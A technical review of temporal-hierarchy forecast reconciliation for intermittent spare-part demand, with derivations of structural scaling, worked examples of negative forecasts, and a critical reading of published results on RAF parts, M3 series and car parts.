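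Shrinkage replaces the sample covariance matrix $\hat{W}$ with $\lambda\hat{D} + (1-\lambda)\hat{W}$, where $\hat{D}$ is the diagonal of $\hat{W}$ and λ lies between 0 and 1. This keeps the variances the same and shrinks every covariance toward zero.

Each year of history supplies only one complete set of 28 errors. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto (2020), in *Cross-temporal forecast reconciliation*, point out that the full sample matrix may have no inverse unless there are more years than nodes. For monthly data that means more than 28 years, but the RAF parts have only seven. Shrinkage makes the matrix invertible but still estimates each covariance from only seven observations.

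Error variances are much harder to estimate when a series is mostly zeros. For the part that sells 10 units with a 0.1 chance each month, a correct forecast of the mean, 1 unit, has a true error variance of 9 in every month. But the chance that seven successive Marches contain no sale is 0.9⁷, or 0.48, and then each March error is −1 and the estimated variance is 1. If April had one sale in the seven years, its estimate is (81 + 6)/7 = 12.4. Hierarchy variance scaling would then give the March forecast twelve times the weight of the April one, purely by chance. Covariances are even harder to estimate, because the chance that March and April both had a sale in the same year, at least once in seven years, is only about 7%.

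Series variance scaling reduces this problem by pooling all 84 monthly errors into one variance. The annual variance still comes from seven errors, which tend to be too small because the model was fitted to the same seven points.

Structural scaling sets W without estimating any error variances. It assumes that the errors for single periods are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the error for a block of k periods has k times the variance of the error for one. For the quarterly hierarchy, W is proportional to diag(4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1). Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos chose it for spare parts because error variances are difficult to estimate for such items. It also works when a manager supplies the annual forecast by judgement and there is no record of past errors.

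An unexpected sale in March produces errors in the monthly, quarterly and annual forecasts at once, so a diagonal W is wrong to treat those errors as unrelated. Forecasters generally accept this inaccuracy. *Probabilistic Reconciliation of Count Time Series* (2022), which extends reconciliation from single numbers to whole distributions, describes a diagonal W as the usual assumption for temporal hierarchies.

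### With flat forecasts, structural scaling is a simple average

Most intermittent-demand methods give flat forecasts. In that case the matrix algebra reduces to something much more familiar. With structural scaling, the reconciled values $b$ minimise the sum over all nodes of

$$\frac{(\hat{y}_{\text{node}} - \text{sum of } b \text{ over the node})^2}{k}.$$

Take any one period t. It belongs to exactly one node at each level. Write $\hat{y}_k(t)$ for the base forecast of that node and $\bar{b}_k(t)$ for the average of the reconciled values inside it. Setting the derivative with respect to $b_t$ to zero gives

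$$\sum_{k} \left( \frac{\hat{y}_k(t)}{k} - \bar{b}_k(t) \right) = 0.$$

Now suppose each level has a flat forecast $\hat{y}_k$, and try a solution with the same value b in every period. Every average inside a node is then b, and the condition is identical for all periods:

$$\sum_k \left( \frac{\hat{y}_k}{k} - b \right) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = \frac{1}{p}\sum_k \frac{\hat{y}_k}{k},$$

where p is the number of levels. The least-squares problem has only one solution, so this is it. Structural scaling of flat forecasts is exactly the simple average of the per-period rates.

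Quarterly data have three levels, and the formula gives the annual forecast a weight of 1/12, the half-year forecast 1/6 and the quarterly forecast 1/3. Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos report the same weights from the matrix calculation, rounded to 0.083, 0.167 and 0.333.

A planner who uses flat forecasts at every level therefore gets the same kind of answer from reconciliation as from IMAPA. Given the same base forecasts, the only difference is that IMAPA also averages in the levels that do not divide 12. Reconciled forecasts are coherent, and so is a simple average of flat rates once the planner multiplies it up to quarters and years.

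If all forecasts are flat and W gives every node at level k the error variance $w_k$, the same derivation shows that the weight on level k is proportional to $k/w_k$. Structural scaling sets $w_k = k$, so the levels get equal weights. The identity matrix sets $w_k = 1$, so in the quarterly hierarchy the annual forecast gets 4/7 of the weight and the quarterly forecast 1/7. Series variance scaling estimates $w_k$ from past errors, so its weights are estimated. If the estimated variances for years, half-years and quarters are in the ratio 6:2:1 instead of 4:2:1, the annual weight falls from 33% to 25%. For a spare part, the annual variance would be estimated from about seven errors.

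Under structural scaling, the reconciled annual total is the simple average of the annual totals at each level, whatever the shape of the forecasts. This follows from adding up the condition above over all the periods in a year. A trend or seasonal pattern at one level can change how demand is spread over the year, but each level still has equal weight in the total.

### How much of a season or trend gets through

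Suppose the annual forecast is 12 units, the half-year forecasts are 8 and 4, and the quarterly forecasts are flat at 3. All three levels agree on the total, but only the half-year model has a season. With $x$ for each quarter of the first half and $12/2 - x$ for each quarter of the second, the condition for the first quarter is

$$\left(\tfrac{12}{4} - 3\right) + \left(\tfrac{8}{2} - x\right) + (3 - x) = 0,$$

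so $x = 3.5$.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual forecast, per quarter | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Half-year forecasts, per quarter | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Quarterly forecasts | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Simple average of the three | 3.33 | 3.33 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Reconciled forecasts | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The reconciled forecast keeps half the difference between the first and second halves of the year, compared with a third under the simple average. It keeps more because an annual forecast of 12 is consistent with any split of 12 units between the halves, so it does not affect the split. The simple average treats the annual figure as a forecast of no seasonality.

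However, reconciliation makes the same mistake with the quarterly forecasts. If they come from TSB, they are flat because TSB has no seasonal term, so their flatness is not evidence that the quarters are alike. W does not distinguish this case from one in which a forecaster looked for a quarterly season and found none. The loss is greater in a monthly hierarchy, because the four-month, quarterly, two-month and monthly forecasts may all be flat. If only the half-year model is seasonal, about 22% of the difference between the halves remains after reconciliation.

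A forecaster who trusts the half-yearly seasonal pattern can raise the assumed error variance of the quarterly forecasts. Making that variance four times as large gives 3.8 and 2.2, which keeps 80% of the difference. This also reduces the weight of the quarterly forecasts in the annual total, so the forecaster cannot adjust the seasonal pattern alone this way. Losing half of the difference may do no harm when the pattern is estimated from seven years of sparse sales, because much of it could be chance.

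Reconciliation keeps less of a trend that appears only in the annual data. Suppose the annual forecast is 16 units, or 4 per quarter, while the other levels stay flat at 3 per quarter. The reconciled forecast for each quarter is (4 + 3 + 3)/3 = 3.33, which keeps one third of the annual model's rise from 3 to 4. In a monthly hierarchy with six levels, the share is one sixth. This is twice the share MAPA would keep, since MAPA averages the trend over twelve levels. If the annual, half-year and four-month models in the monthly hierarchy all forecast the same rise, the reconciled forecast keeps half of it.

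The trend also appears as steps. If the annual model forecasts 16 units for next year and 20 for the year after, the reconciled quarterly forecasts are 3.33 units throughout the first year and 3.67 throughout the second. A planner with a nine-month lead time would see a higher level of demand but no slope within that period.

### Negative forecasts

Reconciliation can produce negative demand from base forecasts that are all positive. The published weights for the first quarter show how:

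$$\tilde{Q}_1 = 0.083\hat{A} + 0.208\hat{H}_1 - 0.042\hat{H}_2 + 0.708\hat{Q}_1 - 0.292\hat{Q}_2 - 0.042\hat{Q}_3 - 0.042\hat{Q}_4$$

A high forecast for the second quarter lowers the first, because the two have to fit inside the same half-year.

Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos give an example with very uneven quarters. The quarterly forecasts add up to 247, the half-year forecasts add up to 235, and the annual forecast is 180. The reconciled total is the average of these, 220.67, so the quarterly forecasts have to be lowered. Structural scaling assigns every quarter the same error variance, whatever its size, so it cuts each quarter in the first half by 7.33 and each in the second by 5.83. The first-quarter forecast starts at 4 and the third-quarter forecast at 3, so both become negative.

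| Node | Base forecast | Reconciled | After one correction | After six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 180 | 220.67 | 222.72 | 223.75 |
| First half | 135 | 129.33 | 130.49 | 131.04 |
| Second half | 100 | 91.33 | 92.24 | 92.71 |
| Q1 | 4 | −3.33 | −1.09 | 0.00 |
| Q2 | 140 | 132.67 | 131.58 | 131.04 |
| Q3 | 3 | −2.83 | −0.97 | 0.00 |
| Q4 | 100 | 94.17 | 93.20 | 92.71 |

Replacing the negative values with zeros would break the sums. The correction instead works in rounds:

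1. Make a vector with the absolute value of each negative forecast and a zero for every other node. Here it holds 3.33 for Q1 and 2.83 for Q3.
2. Multiply the vector by SG. The result is coherent, and for Q1 it is 0.708 × 3.33 − 0.042 × 2.83 = 2.24.
3. Add this to the forecasts. Q1 rises from −3.33 to −1.09, while Q2 falls by 1.09.
4. Repeat until no forecast is below zero by more than a tiny tolerance, such as 10⁻⁸.

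Each round removes about two thirds of what remains, and fewer than 16 rounds were enough here. Wickramasuriya and colleagues proposed a slower alternative that solves the least-squares problem directly under the constraint that no forecast is negative. In this example, the direct solution gives the same values as the quick method, 131.04 for Q2 and 92.71 for Q4. The correction raises the annual total by 1.4%.

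Such cases should be rare for spare parts. When the four quarterly forecasts are identical, a quarter in the first half turns negative only if $\hat{H}_2$ exceeds $2\hat{A} + 5\hat{H}_1 + 8\hat{Q}$. The forecast for the second half would then have to be more than twice the forecast for the whole year, which cannot happen if the forecasts are roughly the right size. A falling trend in the annual data could also produce negative forecasts, because an additive model can extend it below zero. On the RAF parts, Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos had to correct between two and seven of the 5,000 series, depending on the set-up.

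### Results on ordinary data

Athanasopoulos and colleagues tested the method on the 1,428 monthly and 756 quarterly series of the M3 competition. They made base forecasts at every level with automatic ETS and ARIMA models, holding back the last 18 months or 8 quarters. The table gives the change in mean absolute error from the base forecast at the same level, so negative figures are improvements.

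| Data and model | Level forecast | Bottom-up | Hierarchy variance | Series variance | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, ETS | Year | −19.6% | −22.0% | −22.0% | −25.1% |
| Monthly, ETS | Month | 0 | −2.2% | −3.2% | −3.9% |
| Monthly, ARIMA | Year | −28.6% | −33.1% | −32.8% | −33.4% |
| Monthly, ARIMA | Month | 0 | −0.9% | −2.9% | −3.4% |
| Quarterly, ETS | Year | −20.9% | −22.7% | −22.8% | −22.7% |
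| Quarterly, ETS | Quarter | 0 | −0.2% | −1.1% | −0.3% |
| Quarterly, ARIMA | Year | −27.7% | −27.8% | −28.0% | −22.8% |
| Quarterly, ARIMA | Quarter | 0 | −0.3% | −1.1% | +5.5% |

The large gains are in the annual forecasts, and bottom-up achieves most of them by adding up the monthly forecasts. These gains are large mainly because a model fitted to a handful of annual totals forecasts badly. The longer blocks improve the monthly forecasts by the 3% to 4% shown in the monthly rows. On monthly series, the best reconciled forecast had a percentage error of 13.61%, almost the same as MAPA's. On quarterly series, the best had an error of 9.70%, higher than both MAPA's and Theta's.

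Structural scaling was the most accurate method on monthly data with either model, although it does not estimate its weights. On quarterly data with ARIMA, it made the forecasts 5.5% worse, while both versions of variance scaling improved them slightly. This is probably because some ARIMA forecasts at the longer aggregation levels were poor, and fixed weights cannot give them less influence. Equal weights are therefore a good default here, but not always a safe one.

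Athanasopoulos and colleagues used simulations to examine when the longer levels help. They generated monthly series from a seasonal model with steady drift that other researchers had fitted to Belgium's public deficit. They reconciled the forecasts with series variance scaling and varied how much the forecaster knew. With the true model at every level, reconciliation changed the error by at most 0.3%. With the right model but estimated parameters, bottom-up was slightly more accurate than reconciliation, since the monthly data contain the most information. With automatically chosen ARIMA models and four years of history, reconciliation cut the annual error by 66% but the monthly error by only 0.9%.

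The case most relevant to intermittent demand is when the monthly model cannot represent the process. Here the forecaster used ETS, which has an equivalent of this process only at the annual level. The figures are changes in root mean squared error from the base forecasts.

| Years of history | 4 | 12 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years forecast | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Monthly forecasts, reconciled | −1.4% | −7.3% | −11.3% | −17.0% |
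| Annual forecasts, reconciled | −24.7% | +1.6% | +0.5% | −1.8% |
| Annual forecasts, bottom-up | −20.9% | +69.1% | +101.6% | +150.4% |

With 40 years of data, adding up the monthly forecasts gave an annual error two and a half times that of the annual model, because the monthly models missed the drift. Reconciliation added some of the drift to the monthly forecasts and cut their error by 17%. A trend might reach a spare-part forecast in the same way. But with four years of history, reconciliation cut the error by only 1.4%, and the RAF parts have seven years. The forecast horizon also grows with the history in this design, and a missed trend causes larger errors over ten years than over one, so the longer history may not explain all of the larger gain.

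In another simulation, the trend was erratic and gradually faded, which made the annual model less reliable. Reconciliation still reduced monthly errors in nearly every case, by up to 5%.

The paper's case study used 13 weekly series on accident and emergency departments in the UK, from November 2010 to June 2015. Reconciling the ARIMA forecasts cut the error of the weekly forecasts by 17% one week ahead, 16% over 13 weeks and 5% over a full year. The error in the annual total fell by 43%, but that figure comes from one forecast per series, and several of the series are totals of others.

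None of these series was intermittent. Their monthly base models could include trend and seasonality but sometimes missed them, whereas the intermittent-demand methods (Croston's method, SBA and TSB) always miss them. The longer aggregation levels therefore have more to add to those methods' forecasts, but sparse annual data also make it harder to add anything reliable.

### Later versions

Spiliotis and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the forecasting performance of temporal hierarchies*, kept structural scaling but changed the base forecasts that go into it. On 2,045 monthly series from the M3 competition and an earlier one, averaging ETS and ARIMA forecasts with equal weights reduced error by 2.0% on average, and correcting each base forecast by its median past error reduced it by 1.3%. Combining both changes with a rule to protect strong seasonal patterns reduced it by 3.9%.

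Combining methods reduced the error about as much as combining levels. ARIMA forecasts summed from monthly data had an average scaled error of 1.004. Using the hierarchy lowered this to 0.957, while averaging ARIMA with ETS, without the longer levels, lowered it to 0.958. Doing both lowered it to 0.935. When W is the same for both methods, averaging the forecasts before or after reconciliation gives the same result because reconciliation is linear.

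Their seasonal rule addresses the loss of half the season, as in the example above, but for the opposite case, where the monthly series is seasonal and fewer than half of the longer levels are. The forecaster then skips the hierarchy and adds up the monthly forecasts. The rule applied to 150 series, and the improvement was not statistically significant. It would not help with a spare part whose season appears only in the half-year totals, because the monthly series would fail the seasonality test.

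Nystrup, Lindström and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal hierarchies with autocorrelation for load forecasting*, allowed for correlation between successive errors, since a forecast that is too high in one hour is often too high in the next. A diagonal W treats these errors as uncorrelated and so gives the level too much weight. One of their estimators uses all the covariances within each level, which by Di Fonzo and Girolimetto's condition needs more than 12 years of monthly data. Another needs only the correlation $\rho_k$ between successive errors at each level and assumes that errors j blocks apart have correlation $\rho_k^{\,j}$. A forecaster can combine this second estimator with structural scaling, which leaves five correlations to estimate for monthly data. Accounting for correlated errors improved the accuracy of electricity demand forecasts in each of four Swedish price areas and at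 every level.

*Hierarchical forecast reconciliation* (Møller, 2025), a lecture by one of their later co-authors, shows how much the estimate of W matters, even with plentiful data. It compares several choices of W on hourly Swedish demand for the whole country and the same four areas, using a hierarchy of 60 nodes. A diagonal W with one variance per node reduced errors by 2.4% to 3.1%. With the full sample covariance, which has 1,830 values to estimate, results ranged from a 5.2% reduction to a 4.1% increase. Shrinkage reduced errors in all five cases, by 1.3% to 7.4%, but did worse than the diagonal in one of them. Computing the full matrix from the test data, which a forecaster could not do, reduced errors by 8.5% to 15.9%. The covariances therefore contain useful information, but forecasters lose much of the potential gain when they have to estimate them.

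In *Dimensionality reduction in forecasting with temporal hierarchies*, Nystrup, Lindström and colleagues (2021) used an eigendecomposition to keep only the main patterns in the error correlations. This improved accuracy at all levels for electricity demand and financial volatility. In *Heat load forecasting using adaptive temporal hierarchies*, Bergsteinsson, Møller and colleagues (2021) updated the error covariance matrix W as new errors came in. For district heating in greater Copenhagen, this cut the error of a commercial hourly forecast by about 15%.

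An hourly series with a daily hierarchy gives a complete set of errors every day, or 365 sets a year. A monthly series of spare part sales with an annual hierarchy gives one set a year, and most of its monthly values are small errors from months without a sale.

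## Checking whether trend and seasonality were recovered

Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos applied structural scaling to the RAF parts to give monthly forecasts the trend or seasonality that Croston's method, SBA and TSB leave out. Suppose a part always sells 10 units at a time, and its chance of selling in any month falls from 0.15 to 0.05 over several years. The monthly series looks much the same throughout, because most months are empty both at the start (85%) and at the end (95%), and each sale is still 10 units. Expected annual demand, though, falls from 18 units to 6. If the chance is instead 0.15 from January to June and 0.05 from July to December, expected half-year demand alternates between 9 and 3 units. In both cases, the change is in how often orders arrive, which becomes visible only over longer periods. Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos therefore keep the monthly method unchanged and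 adjust its forecasts to fit patterns found in the longer totals.

### Trend and season inside the monthly method

Earlier researchers changed the monthly method itself. In *Adapting Wright's modification of Holt's method to forecasting intermittent demand* (2008), Altay, Rudisill and Litteral used Wright's version of Holt's method. Holt's method smooths a slope as well as a level, and Wright's version was designed for irregularly spaced data. They updated the level and slope only after a sale. This was more accurate than SBA on aircraft parts. Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos object that a falling slope soon drives the forecast to zero while the part is still selling, and that the study measured absolute error, which favours zero forecasts. A rising slope, conversely, eventually implies that the part will sell every month.

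Tipi (2011) reports in *Forecasting Sales of Slow-moving Items* that the trend method gave better service than SBA in every case but held more stock, and that total costs did not differ significantly. These stock results are harder to dismiss, because a method whose forecasts often fell to zero would normally hold less stock.

To account for seasonality, Lindsey and Pavur (2013), in *Assessing a Modification to Croston's Method to Incorporate a Seasonal Component*, multiplied Croston's forecast by a seasonal index. They acknowledge that the index is difficult to estimate when many periods are zero. If a part happened to have no sales in seven successive Marches, its forecast for every later March would be zero. Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos add that Croston's method treats demand size and the interval between demands as independent, whereas a seasonal index links them. Lindsey and Pavur tested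 their method only on simulated data and compared it only with exponential smoothing.

A retailer can avoid the estimation problem by pooling sales across stores. Tipi studied a dryer and a dishwasher at Lowe's, an American home improvement chain, using 2,504 store-level series that each averaged at most 0.3 units a week. For each of four promotional weeks, such as Thanksgiving, the seasonal index was that week's company-wide sales divided by the weekly average for the year. All other weeks had an index of 1. Tipi's new methods outperformed Croston's method, SBA and exponential smoothing on accuracy and stock measures. But every method with the index also updated its forecast during long gaps between sales, so the improvement could have come from either change.

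### The test on the RAF parts

Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos used all 5,000 parts. They held back the last 24 of the 84 months and moved the starting point forward one month at a time, which gave each part 22 forecasts three months ahead, 19 six months ahead and 13 a year ahead. They scored the sum of the monthly forecasts over each horizon because a planner needs the total over the lead time.

The benchmark was TSB on the monthly data, which had beaten Croston's method and SBA in their first trials. They chose its smoothing constants and starting values for each part by minimising

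$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\left|\hat{y}_i - \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} y_j\right|,$$

the total distance between the fitted forecasts and the running average of demand so far. This makes TSB follow the long-run average closely, so extra smoothing has less to improve than it had with the cruder methods in the IMAPA test.

At each level of the hierarchy, they used TSB if the share of empty periods was above a threshold and ETS if it was below. They ran the whole experiment with thresholds of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The software chose among 15 ETS models by AICc, a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. They then reconciled the levels with structural scaling and kept only the monthly forecasts.

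Quantiles for both methods came from the distribution of each method's past errors over the same horizon, smoothed in the same way. The reported measures were bias, root mean squared error (RMSE), pinball loss and an interval score, which is the width of the forecast interval plus a penalty whenever demand falls outside it. Each figure is the geometric mean, over all parts, of the hierarchy's score divided by the score for monthly TSB, so a figure below 1 favours the hierarchy.

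| | 3 months ahead, 10% threshold | 3 months ahead, 40% threshold | 12 months ahead, 10% threshold | 12 months ahead, 40% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts with a trend or season found | 21.6% | 55.6% | 19.4% | 50.2% |
| Size of bias | 0.981 | 0.967 | 0.994 | 0.979 |
| RMSE | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.985 | 0.996 |
| Interval score, 95% | 0.984 | 0.981 | 0.975 | 0.970 |
| Pinball loss, τ = 0.9 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.989 |
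| Pinball loss, τ = 0.95 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.980 |

The results for six months and for the other two thresholds all lie within these ranges. The hierarchy was slightly better in every case. At τ = 0.95 its pinball loss was 0.6% to 2.0% lower. For a single part, this lowers newsvendor cost by the same percentage when a shortage costs 19 times as much as a leftover unit. Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos argue that even small gains matter if the parts are expensive. However, the geometric mean weights cheap and expensive parts equally, so the percentage of money saved could be larger or smaller.

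(The paper's formula for the interval score multiplies each miss by 2/α and defines α as the target probability, 90% or 95%, which gives a multiplier of about 2. In the standard score α is the share outside the interval, and the multiplier is 20 or 40. If this is more than a slip in notation, the score rewards intervals that are far too narrow.)

### Why such small gains are significant

Nearly all of these differences are statistically significant, but the test depends on how many parts improved and ignores the size of each improvement. Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos subtract 50 from the percentage of parts for which the hierarchy beat TSB, then double the result to get the "centred percentage best", which runs from −100 to 100, with zero for a tie. For pinball loss at τ = 0.95, three months ahead with the 10% threshold, the figure is 9.4, so the hierarchy was better for 54.7% of parts.

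If the two methods were equally good, this figure would vary around zero with a standard error of 100/√5,000, or about 1.4. A figure more than 2.8 from zero is therefore significant at the 5% level, and a method can reach that by winning on only 51.4% of parts. The pinball figures are well above this threshold, at 7.5 to 14.5. The interval score figures are 32 to 41, which means the hierarchy won on 66% to 70% of parts. However, the interval score also covers the lower end of the interval, which does not affect how much to stock.

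The test treats the 5,000 parts as independent, but demand for parts fitted to the same aircraft may well rise and fall together, in which case the p-values overstate the evidence.

### Recovered structure or averaging

Raising the threshold let ETS forecast more of the sparse series and more than doubled the share of parts in which ETS found a trend or season. If those patterns were the source of the gain, the gain should have grown, but most quantile scores barely changed. The exception was pinball loss at τ = 0.95 a year ahead, where the gain rose from 0.6% to 2.0%. This is the study's best evidence for recovered structure, since a trend matters most over a long horizon.

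The same change made the point forecasts less accurate. A year ahead, the RMSE gain shrank from 1.5% to 0.4%. The hierarchy had a lower RMSE than TSB for about 55% of parts at the 10% threshold, but for only 49% to 50% at the 40% threshold, where the difference was not significant. Bias improved, however, and a trend that is right on average but badly estimated for individual parts would produce this combination. Demand for these parts may also have been falling, since SBA over-forecast the seventh year in the IMAPA test.

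The interval scores provide a more direct check. With the 10% threshold and a three-month horizon, the hierarchy beat TSB on the 95% interval for 68.4% of parts, while ETS found a trend or seasonality in only 21.6%. Even if the hierarchy won on all of that 21.6%, it must also have won on about 60% of the remaining parts, and a trend or seasonality cannot explain those wins.

Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos credit both explanations. They argue that the hierarchy passes patterns down to the monthly level and also reduces the risk of relying on one poor estimate of the average rate, because it estimates that rate several times from more and less sparse data. They cite the small effect of the threshold as evidence for the second benefit.

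The experiment cannot separate the effect of recovering trend and seasonality from the effect of averaging. It includes neither a simple average calculated directly nor a hierarchy with TSB at every level, which would give a simple average of the levels because all the forecasts are flat. It also does not report separate results for parts with and without trend or seasonality, although that would have required no new forecasts.

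Theory gives some reason to expect gains only where the monthly forecasts are flawed. Neubauer and Filzmoser (2024), in *Rediscovering Bottom-Up*, show that for ARIMA models the optimal reconciliation amounts to adding up the shortest-period forecasts and ignoring the longer levels. Their simulations gave similar results for more complex and possibly misspecified models. TSB is cruder than ARIMA, and longer periods could correct two of its faults, its noisy estimate of the rate and its lack of a trend. Averaging TSB forecasts across levels can help only with the noisy estimate.

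### Trends from five or six annual totals

The full series covers seven years, but the first forecasts use only 60 months. ETS therefore had five annual totals at the start and never more than six.

This small number probably explains why the share of parts with structure barely changed between the 20% and 30% thresholds but rose sharply at 40%. Three months ahead, the share was 43.94% at 20%, 43.98% at 30% (a difference of two parts in 5,000) and 55.6% at 40%. One empty year is 20% of five years or 17% of six, and two empty years are 40% or 33%. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% therefore adds no annual series, while raising it to 40% adds those with two empty years. Half-year and shorter series can qualify between 20% and 30%, but they added almost nothing. The extra patterns at 40% must have come mainly from annual totals, which can have a trend but no season. For seasonality, the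 paper gives one example of a part whose half-year totals alternate, but no count of similar parts.

AICc is also a doubtful way to choose a trend from so few points. With n observations and p parameters, its correction for small samples is

$$\frac{2p(p+1)}{n-p-1}.$$

A linear trend model has five parameters: two smoothing weights, a starting level, a starting slope and the error variance. With six annual totals the denominator is zero, and with five it is negative. If the trends came from annual totals, the software must have chosen them by another rule, which the paper does not describe.

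Automatic model selection can miss a real pattern or fit noise. In a 2016 talk, Kourentzes showed a monthly series with a real trend that the software missed because seasonality accounted for most of the variation. He also asked whether choosing among 30 models leads to over-fitting.

To see how easily chance produces a trend, take the part that sells 10 units with a 0.1 chance each month. It averages 12 units a year and has no trend, but its annual totals have a standard deviation of 10.4. A straight line fitted to six of them has a slope with a standard error of

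$$\frac{10.4}{\sqrt{17.5}} \approx 2.5 \text{ units a year},$$

where 17.5 is the sum of squared distances of the six years from their midpoint. An apparent rise or fall of a fifth of annual demand every year would therefore be quite ordinary. Extending the line to the next year gives a forecast with a standard error of 9.7 units, compared with 4.2 for the plain average of the six totals.

Reconciliation passes on only a sixth of a trend that appears in the annual data alone, which limits the damage from a spurious one. For this part, passing on a sixth of a spurious trend raises the RMSE of next year's forecast by about 0.8%. If demand were really changing by 10% of its average each year, passing on a sixth of the estimated trend would lower the RMSE by about 1.2%. Both effects are about as large as the differences in the RAF results. The small gains therefore do not rule out genuine trends,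 because reconciliation passes on too little of a trend to change the RMSE much in either direction.

Shuffling each part's months at random would show how much of the structure is due to chance, because it removes any trend or seasonality but keeps the same zeros and sale sizes. If ETS still found structure in 40% of the shuffled series, the 44% in the real ones would be weak evidence of trend or seasonality. Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos report no such check. On these same parts, static distributions of demand perform almost as well as the best forecasting methods, which would be surprising if strong trends were common.

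### A test on falling demand

Sanguri, Patra and colleagues (2023), in *Intermittent demand, inventory obsolescence, and temporal aggregation forecasts*, ran the comparison missing from the RAF study. They built one hierarchy with TSB at every level and another with ETS wherever fewer than 40% of periods were empty, and reconciled both with structural scaling. They tested both on simulated series of 120 months, some with stable and some with falling demand, and on car parts with falling demand. The table gives the mean squared error one month ahead, scaled by the square of each series' average demand.

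| Forecast | Simulated, stable | Simulated, falling | Car parts, falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly TSB | 3.322 | 0.772 | 0.476 |
| Monthly TSB or ETS | 3.351 | 0.742 | 0.463 |
| Hierarchy, TSB only | 3.309 | 0.659 | 0.422 |
| Hierarchy, TSB or ETS | 3.320 | 0.242 | 0.346 |
| Best single level, TSB or ETS | 3.308 | 0.101 | 0.351 |

On the simulated falling series, combining levels with TSB alone cut the error by 15%, and allowing ETS cut it by a further 63%. On the car parts, the two reductions were 11% and 18%. ETS made little difference on monthly data, so most of its benefit came from forecasting at the longer periods. Simple averages of the levels gave almost the same errors as reconciliation, with or without ETS, so reconciliation was not needed to carry the trend into the monthly forecast. With stable demand, each step changed the error by less than half a percent.

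The results for falling demand look better than they should because Sanguri and colleagues used the test months to select the series. They generated series until they found ones whose total fell every year, including the final year that the forecasts had to predict. For the car parts, they divided 24 months into four half-years, using the last as the test period, and kept only the 147 of 3,000 parts whose average demand fell each time. A forecaster who extends a decline is bound to do well on such series, but a planner does not know in advance which declines will continue. The 147 parts were also barely intermittent, with an average demand interval of 1.22 months, below the usual cut-off of 1.32.

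For half-year totals of car parts, ETS had only three observations to fit, which would hardly have been enough to identify a trend reliably if the selection had not guaranteed one.

Equal weights also limited how much of the trend was recovered. On the simulated falling series, the best single level had less than half the error of the hierarchy, which diluted the decline with flat forecasts from shorter periods. Sanguri and colleagues also tried estimating the weights, with the constraint that a longer level must get at least as much weight as a shorter one. This reduced the error on falling demand to 0.078, but on stable demand, where there was no trend to recover, it raised the error to 3.589, 8% above the hierarchy's.

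### The comparison that would settle it

A conclusive test would make four forecasts for the same series, without selecting the series by what happened later:

1. TSB on the original data.
2. A hierarchy with TSB at every level.
3. A hierarchy with ETS at the longer levels, restricted to models without trend or season.
4. The same hierarchy with the full choice of ETS models.

The difference between the first and second forecasts measures the benefit of averaging. The difference between the second and third measures the effect of replacing TSB with another way of estimating the average. Sanguri and colleagues could not separate this effect from that of trend. Only the difference between the third and fourth measures how much trend and seasonality were recovered. Running all four forecasts on shuffled copies of the series would show how much of that last difference arises by chance.

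Trend and seasonality should be easier to recover from daily shop sales than from demand for aircraft parts. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (2026) describes the data from the M5 forecasting competition, which contain daily Walmart sales of 3,049 items in ten stores from 2011 to 2016. Five years of daily data provide about 260 weekly totals or 65 four-week totals per item. Many of these totals will be above zero even when most days have no sales, so a model could estimate a trend from dozens of usable points instead of five or six. An annual season would still repeat only about five times, no more often than in the RAF data.

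However, a temporal hierarchy cannot recover the main pattern in daily sales, which is the difference between weekdays. *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down* (2026) describes strong weekday differences as typical of retail data. Because seven is a prime number, the only levels that divide a week evenly are the day and the week, and every weekly total contains each weekday once. If the daily forecasts are flat, reconciling them with a weekly total moves all seven days up or down together. The forecaster has to estimate the weekday pattern from the daily data, which include about 260 Mondays in five years. Daily data are also needed to estimate the jump in sales on days when the government pays out food assistance, because a total over a longer period can include the jump without showing which day it happened.

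No published study seems to have run this four-way comparison on retail data. *Discrete forecast reconciliation* (2023) simulates a similar setting in which daily demand is either zero or one. It generates a seasonal weekly total first, citing Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos for the idea that patterns appear at higher aggregation levels. Because the simulation assumes this idea is correct, it can test whether reconciliation works under that assumption, but not whether the assumption holds for real demand.

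Other studies of shop data aggregate across products instead of time periods. Damato and colleagues reconciled daily sales forecasts for 118 pasta products with forecasts of the totals for four brands and the whole range. The two most effective methods, both designed for count data, improved on the unreconciled forecasts on every score except those for the two highest quantiles, which matter most to a planner with a high service target.

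## Producing quantiles for the lead time that agree across levels

Reconciliation makes forecasts of average demand add up across levels, but planners set stock by a quantile, and quantiles do not add up. Suppose a part sells 5 units in a month with probability 0.04 and otherwise sells nothing. The 95% quantile is zero in every month, because the chance of no sale is 0.96, so the twelve monthly quantiles sum to zero. If the months are independent, the probability over a year is 0.613 for no sales, 0.919 for at most one and 0.989 for at most two, so the 95% quantile for the year is two sales, or 10 units. A planner who relied on the sum of the monthly quantiles would hold no stock and run short in 39% of years.

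Adding quantiles can also give far too much stock. If the monthly chance rises from 0.04 to 0.06, the sum of the monthly quantiles jumps from 0 to 60 units while the annual quantile stays the same.

| Chance of a sale in a month | 95% quantile for a month | Sum over 12 months | 95% quantile for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.06 | 5 | 60 | 10 |

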